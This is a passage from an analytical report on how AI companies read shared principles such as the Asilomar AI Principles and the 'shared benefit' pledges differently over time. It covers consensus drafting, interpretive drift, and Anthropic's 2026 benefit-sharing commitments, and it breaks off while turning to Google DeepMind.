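# How AI companies read the same vague principles differently, and how drafting can limit it

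## What the principles say and what counts as drift

Since 2015, AI companies and their leaders have endorsed many general principles for how the technology should develop, such as that AI should benefit everyone or that developers should not let competition weaken their safety standards. Most of these principles are one sentence long and include no test of success. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported that at least 84 public and private initiatives had published such principles.

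Two companies can endorse the same principle, act in opposite ways, and both say that they comply. Suppose the principle is that AI should benefit as many people as possible. The first company publishes the weights of its best model (the numbers that make it up), so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The second sells access through its own website and keeps its weights private, because it believes a few of the people who downloaded them would do great harm. Each can explain, without obvious bad faith, how its choice benefits the most people. An outsider who thinks one of them is wrong can argue about the consequences, but cannot settle the argument by citing the principle.

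Mittelstadt expected companies to interpret the same principles differently. People can sincerely hold conflicting readings of words such as "fairness" and "dignity", and they appear to agree until somebody puts the principle into practice. Mittelstadt also found it hard to dismiss the less charitable view that companies publish principles to delay regulation. It is difficult for outsiders to tell a company that does this from one that is sincere.

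A *principle* is a general statement of what an organization should aim at or avoid, with no stated test of success. A *commitment*, by contrast, is a statement that a named organization will or will not do something. A *signatory* is whoever has formally endorsed a text, and it matters a good deal whether that was a person or a company.

### Five Asilomar principles

The best-known set came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The organizer was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and the final list held the 23 statements that at least 90% of participants supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Five of them bear on sharing and racing. The wording is that of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017):

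- Principle 5, on race avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."
- Principle 14, on shared benefit, reads: "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible."
- Under principle 15, on shared prosperity, the economic gains from AI "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity."
- Principle 18, on an AI arms race, reads: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided."
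- Under principle 23, on the common good, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and also "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization."

Only principle 5 has a subject that could act on it, the "teams developing AI systems". The other four don't specify who should do the benefiting, sharing, avoiding or developing. A company can therefore agree fully with principle 15 and still think the tax authorities are responsible for the sharing.

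Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", covers corner-cutting on safety, and principle 18, "AI Arms Race", covers only weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Neither bans racing to build more powerful AI, though a reader could easily think so from the headings. A company that trains larger models as fast as its money allows stays within principle 5 if it runs every customary safety check. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed the principles, explained his support for principle 18 by pointing to the arms race already under way between militaries. In June 2018 the Future of Life Institute followed that principle with a pledge on weapons alone, whose signers agree that nobody should ever leave the decision to take a human life to a machine.

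Bill Hibbard, a writer on AI safety, responded within weeks in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017). He welcomed the weapons principle but warned that it leaves out AI arms races in economics and politics. He refused to sign the list, mainly because it had no principle requiring openness about what advanced AI systems are for and how they work. Without that openness, Hibbard argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to resolve the ambiguities reasonably.

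California's legislature provided a real case of one text serving two purposes when it endorsed all 23 principles the next year. In the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman who led the effort, said the endorsement would help reinforce the state's "competitive edge" in AI. In the same piece, Jessica Cussins, the institute's policy lead, called for new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". One person could hold both views, but they are in tension, and the two speakers offered them as reasons for endorsing the same list.

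### Who signed, and for whom

Individuals, not companies, signed the Asilomar principles. The institute's 2018 announcement attributes the endorsements to "AI research leaders at" Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, signed, as did Elon Musk and Google's Jeff Dean. By June 2023 the list had grown to 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, according to the resolution text in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), and anyone can still add a name through a form on the institute's website. Hassabis's signature is evidence of what he supported, but it did not oblige Google to do anything.

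Job titles make it harder to tell whether a person has signed for their company. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence May 2023 warning about extinction, lists Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The titles identify the signers and add weight, but they do not show that the signers were acting for their employers. By contrast, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, Hugging Face, Scale AI and dozens of other companies had signed as companies a March 2024 open letter started by the venture capitalist Ron Conway.

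California's endorsement did not make the Asilomar principles binding either, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledged when it announced the vote. In 2023 a nearly identical resolution passed the state Assembly 74 to 0 and then died in the Senate. The committee analysis of that second resolution, which CalMatters reproduces, contains a small example of how readers read their own meaning into a general text. The resolution's author explained that the principles are meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits. None of the 23 principles mentions profit, though this may be a fair guess at their spirit.

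Companies themselves adopted similar wording by other routes. The earliest was the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched in September 2016, each with a representative on its ten-member board, as Fortune (2016) reported. It published eight tenets that same week, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016). That was about four months before the Asilomar list. The first of the Partnership on AI's *Tenets* is nearly identical to Asilomar principle 14, including the phrase "benefit and empower as many people as possible", so any borrowing would have been from the Partnership's list.

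The two sentences begin differently. Principle 14 uses "should", while the tenet uses "We will seek to ensure". The tenet makes the members responsible, but they promise only an effort, not a particular result. The line above the tenets softens this further, since members only "endeavor to uphold" them. Together, these qualifications leave an outsider very little to check. The other tenets don't mention superintelligence or corner-cutting between rivals. The closest they come to weapons is a general opposition to technologies that would violate international conventions or human rights.

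The Partnership on AI's *Annual report 2025* (2026) still uses the phrase, with the Partnership itself as the subject of "seeks to ensure". The aim is now that AI technologies "are built to benefit" as many people as possible, and a technology can meet that aim without actually benefiting them.

Companies have also put such language in their own charters, the best known being OpenAI's from 2018, and in voluntary commitments they negotiated with governments, first with the White House in July 2023 and then around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. These texts are tied to named companies, but what they mean is still unclear. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that all 16 companies that signed made essentially the same commitments, although they do quite different things, and criticized companies for judging their own compliance. Developers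 also publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the same complaint about these frameworks, because the lab defines safety, evaluates itself against its own definition and interprets the result.

| Date | Text | Who endorsed it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
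| January 2015 | Open letter on robust and beneficial AI | Individuals, including DeepMind's three co-founders | CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) |
| September 2016 | Partnership on AI's eight tenets | Five companies at launch | Fortune; Xconomy |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Individuals | Future of Life Institute |
| April 2018 | OpenAI Charter | OpenAI, for itself | The Charter |
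| June 2018 | Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge | 5,218 signatories | Future of Life Institute |
| August 2018 | Resolution supporting the Asilomar principles | California's legislature | Future of Life Institute |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Individuals, with job titles | CalMatters; Center for AI Safety |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Companies, 16 in the end | *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* |
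| March 2024 | Open letter started by Ron Conway | Companies | Fortune |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Companies | *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* |
| September 2025 | Call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | More than 106,000 signatories | Future of Life Institute |
| March 2026 | Annual report repeating the "benefit and empower" phrase | Partnership on AI | Partnership on AI |

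### Vague, ambiguous, general and contested

Critics tend to call all of this wording vague. Often they mean something else, and the cure depends on which fault the wording has.

On the usual philosophical account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a word is *vague* to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Superintelligence" in principle 23 is vague because a system that outdoes every mathematician but could not run a small shop is neither clearly superintelligent nor clearly not. Some cases are borderline only because evidence is lacking. It may be uncertain today whether a model can talk a novice through making a nerve agent, and better tests may settle that next month. But no test will settle what "superintelligence" covers. A company can announce a cut-off, but doing so slightly changes the word's meaning. The encyclopedia's example is a two-headed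 man who loses one head. A speaker can define "decapitate" as "remove a head" and conclude that the man has been decapitated. Listeners may think the speaker has discovered something about the old word, when he has introduced a new word with the same spelling.

An *ambiguous* expression has two or more separate meanings, and its author can say which one applies. "AI arms race" can mean a competition in weapons or, more loosely, any escalating rivalry over AI, which is how Hibbard used it. The words "in lethal autonomous weapons" remove the ambiguity from principle 18.

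*General* wording covers many different things, and may cover all of them clearly. "AI systems" in principle 5 clearly includes both a spam filter and the most advanced chatbot. General wording gives a company latitude. A company that promises to publish "safety information" can keep that promise with two pages or two hundred.

*Contested* wording is the hardest to fix. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1955) describes concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Respectable arguments sustain these disputes but cannot end them. "Shared broadly" in principle 15 seems to be one of these concepts. Hibbard pointed out that subsistence payments to people who lose their jobs could pass for sharing, even alongside enormous wealth for the owners of AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who did sign, connected the same principle with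 a more egalitarian society worldwide. No measurement would show which reading is correct, because the readers disagree about what people owe one another.

Bowker and Atkinson (2026) write in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, an essay about medical education, that "precision cures vagueness", but a sharper definition of a contested concept only chooses one side's meaning over the others. Somebody may still have to choose, as examiners do when they pass or fail a student, and Bowker and Atkinson ask only that they admit to having made a value judgment. One of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept is that the parties share an original model that each claims to represent truly, as rival schools of medicine claim the same founding physician. This condition may not hold for AI, because it is not obvious that AI companies have any such model of "shared benefit". The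 label may therefore fit only loosely, but the companies disagree over values whether or not it fits.

### Divergence, drift, revision and breach

In an invented example, two companies, Alder and Birch, adopt the same commitment in 2021, "We will share our safety research with other developers".

In 2022 Alder shares by publishing every safety paper its staff write, while Birch shares by inviting three rivals to a closed briefing once a year. Neither company has changed its interpretation of the wording. This is *divergence*, in which different organizations give the same wording different meanings at the same time.

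By 2025 Alder publishes only short summaries, months after it releases each model, and says that this is all that sharing ever required. The sentence on its website hasn't changed since 2021. This is *interpretive drift*, a change over time in what people think a wording requires or permits, while the wording stays the same or nearly so. To see it, an observer has to compare Alder's current reading with its earlier one, which often nobody wrote down.

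Alder might instead have announced a new sentence: "We will share our safety research where commercially practical." That would be a *revision*, an open change to the wording. The new promise would be weaker, but anyone could see that it had been weakened and when. An unannounced edit falls between drift and revision, because old copies of the page will show the change but most readers will go on relying on the sentence they remember.

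*Breach* is conduct that no reasonable reading of the wording allows. If Birch cancels the briefings, publishes nothing and shows its results to nobody outside the company, it is in breach, whatever explanation it offers. The looser a commitment is, the more conduct it can reasonably be read to allow, so a clean record under a loose commitment is weak evidence that a company has behaved well. The line between drift and breach is not sharp. Alder's summaries could shrink to a paragraph and then to a list of titles, and sensible people would disagree about when Alder had stopped sharing.

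Political scientists mostly use "drift" in a different sense from this report. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) applies it to rules that stay fixed while circumstances change. One example is the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law. The paper uses "conversion" for cases where people turn an existing rule to a new purpose. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 against business trusts that were "in restraint of trade", and corporations later persuaded federal courts that union organizing was in restraint of trade too. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) use interpretation to separate the two. They define drift as a change in effects with no change in the rules "or their interpretation", while conversion often works through new readings of ambiguous rules.

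Interpretive drift is therefore closer to what these writers call conversion, though the two are not identical. In conversion, people deliberately redirect a rule, whereas a company's reading of its own promise can change a little each year without anyone planning it.

Drift in the political scientists' sense also happens to AI texts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's leading model. A permanent rule with that threshold would have covered only the most advanced projects in 2023, but it would now cover a great many ordinary ones, even if everybody still read it the same way. Galvin and Hacker note that lawmakers guard against this with automatic updates, such as linking a benefit to inflation. A threshold that moved with the field would do the same for AI. It would not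 help with Alder's summaries, because that dispute is over what "share" means and nobody outside Alder has the authority to settle it.

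## How drafting by consensus leaves the meaning open

People can agree to a sentence while disagreeing about what it requires, and some ways of drafting make this more likely. The Asilomar principles are a useful example because the organizers explained how they wrote them, and several supporters said soon afterwards how they interpreted them.

### From a long list to 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute held the 2017 conference to find the AI community's shared vision for AI, if it had one. Its staff first read existing reports on the opportunities and threats from AI, and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They condensed the list into draft principles by looking for views that overlapped or that they could simplify. This probably removed some detail before anybody voted. For example, if one report proposed a tax on AI profits and another proposed free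 public access, the two would share only the idea that more people should gain from AI.

Before the conference, the institute surveyed the attendees, asking for improvements and additional principles, and revised the list significantly. At Asilomar, small groups went through the revised list. They proposed several new principles, reworded existing ones and, in several cases, wrote competing versions of the same principle. The institute then surveyed all the attendees on each version of each principle. Each of the 23 principles it published had at least 90% support.

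Scott Alexander, a blogger who attended, described the group discussions in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He thought most of the proposed principles were "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch brilliant people debate them. His table had a good moderator and reached what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer. At other tables, according to his girlfriend, people "did everything short of come to blows". They may have argued so fiercely because of what the principles might later justify, but Alexander doesn't report the arguments, because the conference discouraged attendees from repeating who had said what.

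He also noticed how well the event made everyone aware that everyone else valued research on aligning AI's goals with human ones. He wrote that it did so in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

### What a 90% rule selects for

In a hypothetical example, 100 people vote on four versions of a principle about sharing, and each person can support as many versions as they like.

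| Version | Votes | Passes at 90%? | Passes with a simple majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits of AI should be shared broadly | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| Developers should publish their models' weights | 40 | No | No |
| Developers should pay part of their profits into a public fund | 55 | No | Yes |
| Developers should give people in poor countries free access | 70 | No | Yes |

At a 90% threshold, only the first version passes, and it is the only one that doesn't specify what a developer should do. It passes because people can vote for it if they like any one way of carrying it out, even if they have different ways in mind. Here 95 people like at least one of the three specific proposals, and quite possibly none of them likes all three. A company that later publishes its weights can cite a principle that 95 people endorsed, although only 40 of them supported publishing weights.

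A 90% threshold can also reject a sentence when few voters object to each part of it. If a sentence makes two separate demands, each acceptable to 94% of voters, and objections to one are unrelated to objections to the other, about 88% of voters will accept both (0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.88), so the sentence fails. The drafters can get it passed by deleting a demand or by loosening the wording until fewer voters object.

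Under a simple majority, the public fund and free access would have passed, despite 45 and 30 people respectively opposing them. The list would have been more precise, but far fewer people would have wanted to sign it. That would have been a worse result for organizers who hoped to show the world a common position.

The institute's account omits the losing versions and their votes, so it is unclear how closely the real vote resembled the invented one. The rule did not remove all detail. Principle 18 passed even though it names a particular class of weapons, presumably because nearly everyone present already opposed an arms race in them.

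A consensus meeting can produce fairly specific rules. In February 1975, 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met at the same conference center to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA (genetic material that researchers combine from different organisms). *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts that the organizers recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms, and that in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the organizers, attributed the meeting's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address.

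The 2017 attendees had a much harder task. They came from computing, economics, law, philosophy and other fields, and their list of principles ranged from data privacy to superintelligence. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who took part, described the conference to Gizmodo as "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity". Mittelstadt gives the same explanation for AI ethics in general, arguing that when people with very different backgrounds and interests have to find common values, they end up with abstract ones.

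The 90% was also measured only among people the institute had invited. Hibbard, who refused to sign, had attended its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico but was not at Asilomar. He wrote that he or either of two colleagues could have argued there for a strong transparency principle. Three more votes would hardly have changed the totals, but the small groups could add principles, so one determined person might have brought a new one to the vote.

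### What supporters took shared benefit to mean

The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists full interviews with 15 researchers about the principles. Another of the institute's articles, *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018), collects several people's views on principle 14, that AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Nearly all of these people liked the principle, but for different reasons.

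Joshua Greene, a psychology professor at Harvard, read the principle as a statement about ownership. Some person, company or nation will be the first to have the most powerful AI, and Greene wanted people to agree, before anyone knows who that will be, that the AI is "not a private good".

Susan Craw, an AI researcher, answered "definitely a yes", then explained that she took the principle to cover AI technologies "taken as a whole". On her reading, no individual technology has to benefit lots of people.

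Greene and Craw could easily disagree about a case in which one company builds by far the most powerful system and uses it only to trade shares for its owners, while other companies sell useful AI products to billions of people. Craw's reading allows this, because AI technologies as a whole are benefiting a great many people. Greene's reading doesn't, because the company is keeping for itself what he said nobody should own.

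John Havens, who ran an AI ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, wanted to add something like "issues of wealth, GDP, notwithstanding" to the text. He meant that AI should benefit people regardless of what they can afford. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy went further than the text and spoke of benefits to all of humanity, "making all of us wealthier and healthier". Unlike "all of us", the text's "as many people as possible" allows a developer to say that some people were out of reach.

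Lin, the philosopher, objected that the reasoning behind the principle implied consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. He warned that this view might justify torturing a few people if it made the larger community happier. The principle does not quite commit anyone to that, because strictly read it concerns how many people benefit, not how much, and under principle 11 AI should also be compatible with human dignity and rights. But the list does not rank its principles, so readers who put rights first and readers who put the number of people who benefit first can both find support in it.

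Lin signed anyway, and said in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) that the institute had usefully consolidated earlier sets of principles. He thought the result seemed to head in the right direction but would "take work to clarify". He raised the same difficulty about principle 1, which sets "beneficial intelligence" as the goal of research. "Beneficial" means different things to different people, he said, and a policy that benefits most people usually goes against somebody's interests.

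Lin's best example was principle 21, which requires efforts against AI risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact". He asked whether to judge this by probability, by the scale of the damage, or by the product of the two. His figure was a 0.000001% chance of a catastrophe that affects everyone. That risk is negligible if judged by probability alone, but it outranks almost every other risk if judged by damage alone. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of 80 lives if the catastrophe would kill the roughly eight billion people now alive, and ten million if it would also prevent a quadrillion future lives. Developers who all accept principle 21 could therefore spend nothing or most of their safety budget on this risk.

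Principle 19 divided its signers in another way. It opens with "There being no consensus" and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's future abilities. At least 90% of the attendees supported it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist, told the Future of Life Institute that as a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions, but that the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply an immediate danger from superhuman AI. He was much more worried about job losses. Yampolskiy took the same principle as a reason to assume that AI will become "maximally capable" and to prepare for it.

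The institute had admitted that the list was "certainly open to differing interpretations", in a passage that Inverse quoted. The interviews show that interpretations differed from the start, though there were only a handful, mostly with academics, and they cannot show how everyone at the conference understood the text. This makes later drift hard to measure, since "shared benefit" may have had no single original meaning for a company to drift from.

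### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements between people whose underlying reasons differ "incompletely theorized agreements" (Sunstein, 1995). His main examples are court cases in which judges agree on a result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without having to agree on any fundamental principle. Two judges might both rule that a city must allow a protest march, one because open debate makes for better government, the other because people have a right to speak their minds. Sunstein observes that when judges disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

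In the Asilomar process, the opposite happened, because participants disagreed about particulars and the abstract versions remained. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also recognizes agreement on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech or equality under the law, and distinguishes it from agreement on particular doctrines and practices. People writing a constitution need the abstract kind, or they would never finish. But a constitution usually comes with courts that decide what its phrases require, and the Asilomar principles had nothing similar.

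Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They wanted cooperation between researchers who worry mainly about AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry mainly about far more capable future systems. In their view, an incompletely theorized agreement makes sense if people share an urgent practical problem and are unlikely to resolve their underlying dispute soon. One of their examples is a set of norms on publishing AI research that could be misused. Both groups could support the same cautious rule, one because they fear misinformation or the abuse of vulnerable people, and the other because they fear what open publication would mean once AI is very advanced.

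Stix and Maas also describe three ways such agreements can go wrong. The parties may not know where their agreement ends, so it can collapse when a new case comes up. The agreement is also a stopgap, and settling on one policy early may cut short a conversation that would have led both parties to a better one. Finally, they may agree only on a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", when they needed something like a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because the parties have stopped discussing their differences without agreeing on a policy.

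Several Asilomar principles fit that description fairly well, although the interviews are evidence that the discussion did continue for a while. As a remedy, Stix and Maas suggest tying the agreement to concrete, actionable policies. This would have been difficult at Asilomar, where a concrete policy needed 90% support.

### Whether vague principles do any good

A reasonable argument for vague wording is that it lets people agree now and work out the details once they know more. The Asilomar attendees were writing in January 2017, almost six years before the release of ChatGPT, and detailed rules from then would have been written for quite different systems. In *From Principles to Process*, Yilma (2025) similarly argues that AI principles for a specific field give better guidance but may not keep up with the technology, whereas general ones can stay applicable as it changes.

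The guidelines that followed the 1975 conference show how early precision can go wrong. A reader's comment under the Slate Star Codex post quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who thought parts of them were "plainly absurd". They based containment on how dangerous the source organism was, even if a fragment of its DNA could do nothing on its own. Brenner joked that, by that logic, lion DNA needed stricter containment than cat DNA.

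Vague principles can also lead to binding law. Yilma describes the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI as a temporary step toward the AI Act that followed. But he thinks it is unclear how much the principles published by civil society groups have influenced any legislation. The argument that vagueness leaves room to learn is much weaker if nobody ever fills in the details.

By 2019, the number of such documents was attracting criticism. The survey behind Mittelstadt's figure of 84 initiatives appeared that year, and others noted that the documents were similar and often echoed four long-standing principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt warned against treating this similarity as real consensus. He argued that broad support for a principle does not justify the more specific norms people derive from it, so each step from the general to the specific needs its own justification. In the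 invented vote, for example, the 95 votes for sharing do not show that those voters support publishing weights.

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, went further and called AI ethics principles "meaningless principles". He cites, for example, the Montreal principles' aim of promoting the "well-being of all sentient creatures". AI can help people communicate and do business while its carbon emissions harm other animals, and a company can point to whichever effect it likes. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had worried that developers would go "ethics shopping" among rival codes for the norms that suited them. Munn replied that they may not need to, because they can define a word such as "justice" to fit a product they have already designed.

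Munn also cites evidence that principles have little effect on behavior. Thomas Hagendorff's 2020 review of 22 sets of guidelines found that they had no enforcement mechanisms and that economic incentives easily overrode their values. In one experiment, software developers and students told to consider a professional code of ethics decided no differently from a control group. In interviews at five companies developing AI, everyone said that ethics was important but that their development work did not take it into account.

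This is good evidence that publishing principles achieves little by itself, but "useless" is too strong. Five companies is a small sample, the experiment tested a general code for computing professionals, and Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which codes did affect behavior when organizations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. Munn also argues that work on principles takes limited money and attention away from things like auditing, which could hold even if principles have some effect.

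Blue and Hogan object to who does the drafting. They argue that Asilomar's organizers used an invitation-only meeting to set the agenda, promote longtermism (the view that protecting people in the far future is a moral priority), limit public participation and strengthen industry's control over AI governance. They say principle 14 does not indicate how its benefits would come about in an unequal world. They also quote Berg, who warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is too late for scientists to settle its regulation in this way.

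Their evidence about participation is strong. Leading critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent, and the wider public had no say in the agenda. The charge about longtermism is weaker, since only five of the 23 principles are listed under longer-term issues. It is harder still to establish that anyone intended the wording to protect industry. Munn mentions a member of a European expert group who called its guidelines "deliberately vague". Some drafters may well be vague on purpose, but a 90% rule will produce vague sentences even if everyone in the room is sincere, and companies get the same freedom either way.

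More recent work focuses less on wording than on what happens after publication. Yilma reports that one inventory held 173 sets of AI ethics guidelines by January 2024, and that their drafters rarely engaged with one another. He compares the guidelines with "internet bills of rights", declarations of digital rights that multiplied after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance and then lost momentum. He argues that AI principles need a lasting institutional process to clarify them and give them legitimacy if they are to avoid losing momentum too, but he does not fully explain how that process would work.

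## Shared benefit: what each company counts as sharing

Unlike most of the people Conn interviewed about shared benefit, AI companies have products to sell, and how they read the phrase affects what they charge, publish and give away. Google, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta) helped launch the Partnership on AI, whose first tenet is to benefit and empower "as many people as possible". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a similar aim, "the long-term benefit of humanity", in its certificate of incorporation.

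### Five things to fill in

Nobody can check whether a company has lived up to such a phrase without first answering five questions:

- What does the company share? It could be access to AI, income from it, ownership of the company, a say in its decisions, or scientific results.
- With whom? The recipients might be customers, people who lose their jobs, the citizens of one country, or everyone.
- Compared with what? People may be better off than they would be without the company's product, but worse off than before AI existed.
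- By when? A benefit could arrive this year or after decades of growth.
- Who must provide it? It could be the company, its owners, or a government that taxes them.

Suppose a developer called Cedar lets 900 million people use its best model for free. It makes $90 billion a year in profit from business customers and pays all of it to its shareholders, a few thousand wealthy people and funds.

Cedar passes easily if sharing means access, but fails if it means income, because only the shareholders get any of the profit. It also fails on ownership, since using the model gives nobody a stake in the company, and on decisions, since the 900 million users can't vote on what Cedar builds or stop it from ending the free service. Whether it passes on scientific results depends on whether it publishes any.

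The other four questions complicate even the pass. Only about one in nine people in the world are users. A user might be a translator who likes the free model but has lost most of her work to AI. She is better off than if Cedar started charging, but worse off than before AI could translate. Cedar has also never promised to keep the service free, so it could end free access tomorrow without breaking its word.

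The answer also depends on which principle is applied. Under Asilomar principle 14, AI technologies should "benefit and empower" people, and a free model plausibly does both. Cedar would be much harder to defend under principle 15, which is that the economic gains from AI "should be shared broadly".

### Anthropic: from free credits to a 5% stake

During 2026 Anthropic promised or proposed nearly every kind of sharing on the list. The simplest is access. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) noted that Claude was already available in most countries, as were its main rivals. Anthropic also gives discounts to nonprofits and scientific institutions. Fortune (June 2026) reported on Claude Corps, a program whose members Anthropic pays to work with nonprofits. At least 400 host organizations were each to receive $10,000, a total of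 at least $4 million, plus free Claude credits.

In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) made a much larger promise, committing 5% of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. A month later, Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion, which would make the 5% worth about $75 billion. Anthropic wrote that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", and ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

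The size of the initial stake and the ban on political giving are fairly easy to check. The recipients are harder to check, because Anthropic has only given examples of what it "might explore". The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so moving shares into it gives the public nothing until the fund starts giving money away.

Even the arithmetic leaves some room for interpretation. The board may add another 2% of the shares "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline". Suppose Anthropic's value grows to three times the baseline. If each step is half of the baseline, the company has passed four steps and the board may add 8%. If each step is a 50% increase on the value at the previous step, it has passed only two and the board may add 4%. On either reading, the increase is at the board's discretion, so it could choose to add nothing.

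Separately, all seven founders pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. Forbes estimated at the time that each was worth about $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion in total. The company's value has since risen several times over. Employees can pledge shares too, and Anthropic matches them. About half take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic says that, all together, roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good". That would be about $300 billion at the offering price, but only a quarter of it is the fund's initial stake. Where much of the rest goes depends on what the founders and employees consider good causes.

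Anthropic's policy proposals assign much of the work to governments. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) grouped measures for the United States by how badly AI disrupts employment:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with workers changing jobs faster | Investment accounts for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance and monthly payments to people who have used it up |
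| Above historical peaks | New taxes and ways to redistribute income, with basic income and public wealth funds among the candidates |

Fortune (2026) reported an unemployment rate of 4.3% at the time, so the country was still below the first level. Anthropic wants the accounts to start early anyway, because investments need years to grow. It was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the worst case, though it listed possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use. It has committed $200 million to studying AI's economic effects, and it says one of the research fund's priorities is to build workers' stakes in AI-driven growth before disruption arrives.

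Anthropic comes close to stating a general duty in one sentence of the framework, which says that AI companies whose returns prove "transformative" are obliged to ensure the money is "broadly shared". Anthropic gives no figure for "transformative" or "broadly". A company with $100 billion in annual profit could say that its returns were not yet transformative, so the obligation had not started. Anthropic also says it is willing to pay its "fair share", which is probably a contested phrase in Gallie's sense.

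Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes two main centers of power over the company's decisions. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. None of this gives a vote to the people who are supposed to benefit, though the trustees, who are appointed, may well act in their interest.

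In November, Anthropic (2026) announced a public sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, roughly 5% of the company. This spreads ownership to more people, but only to those who buy shares.

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) cites outside experts who think Anthropic's legal form leaves it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when benefiting the public becomes costly. Most of what Anthropic had delivered by then, such as discounts and credits, also helps it win customers. The fund would be a better test, because it would mean giving away shares worth $75 billion.

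### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's mission, as Dennis and colleagues quote it, is to "ensure AI benefits everyone and helps solve the biggest challenges facing humanity". "Everyone" is stronger than "as many people as possible", but Google DeepMind has mostly shared products and scientific tools. In January 2025 anyone could send its Gemini 1.5 Pro model up to 50 free requests a day through a programming interface. That is enough for a student to experiment with, but not for a clinic to run a service for its patients.

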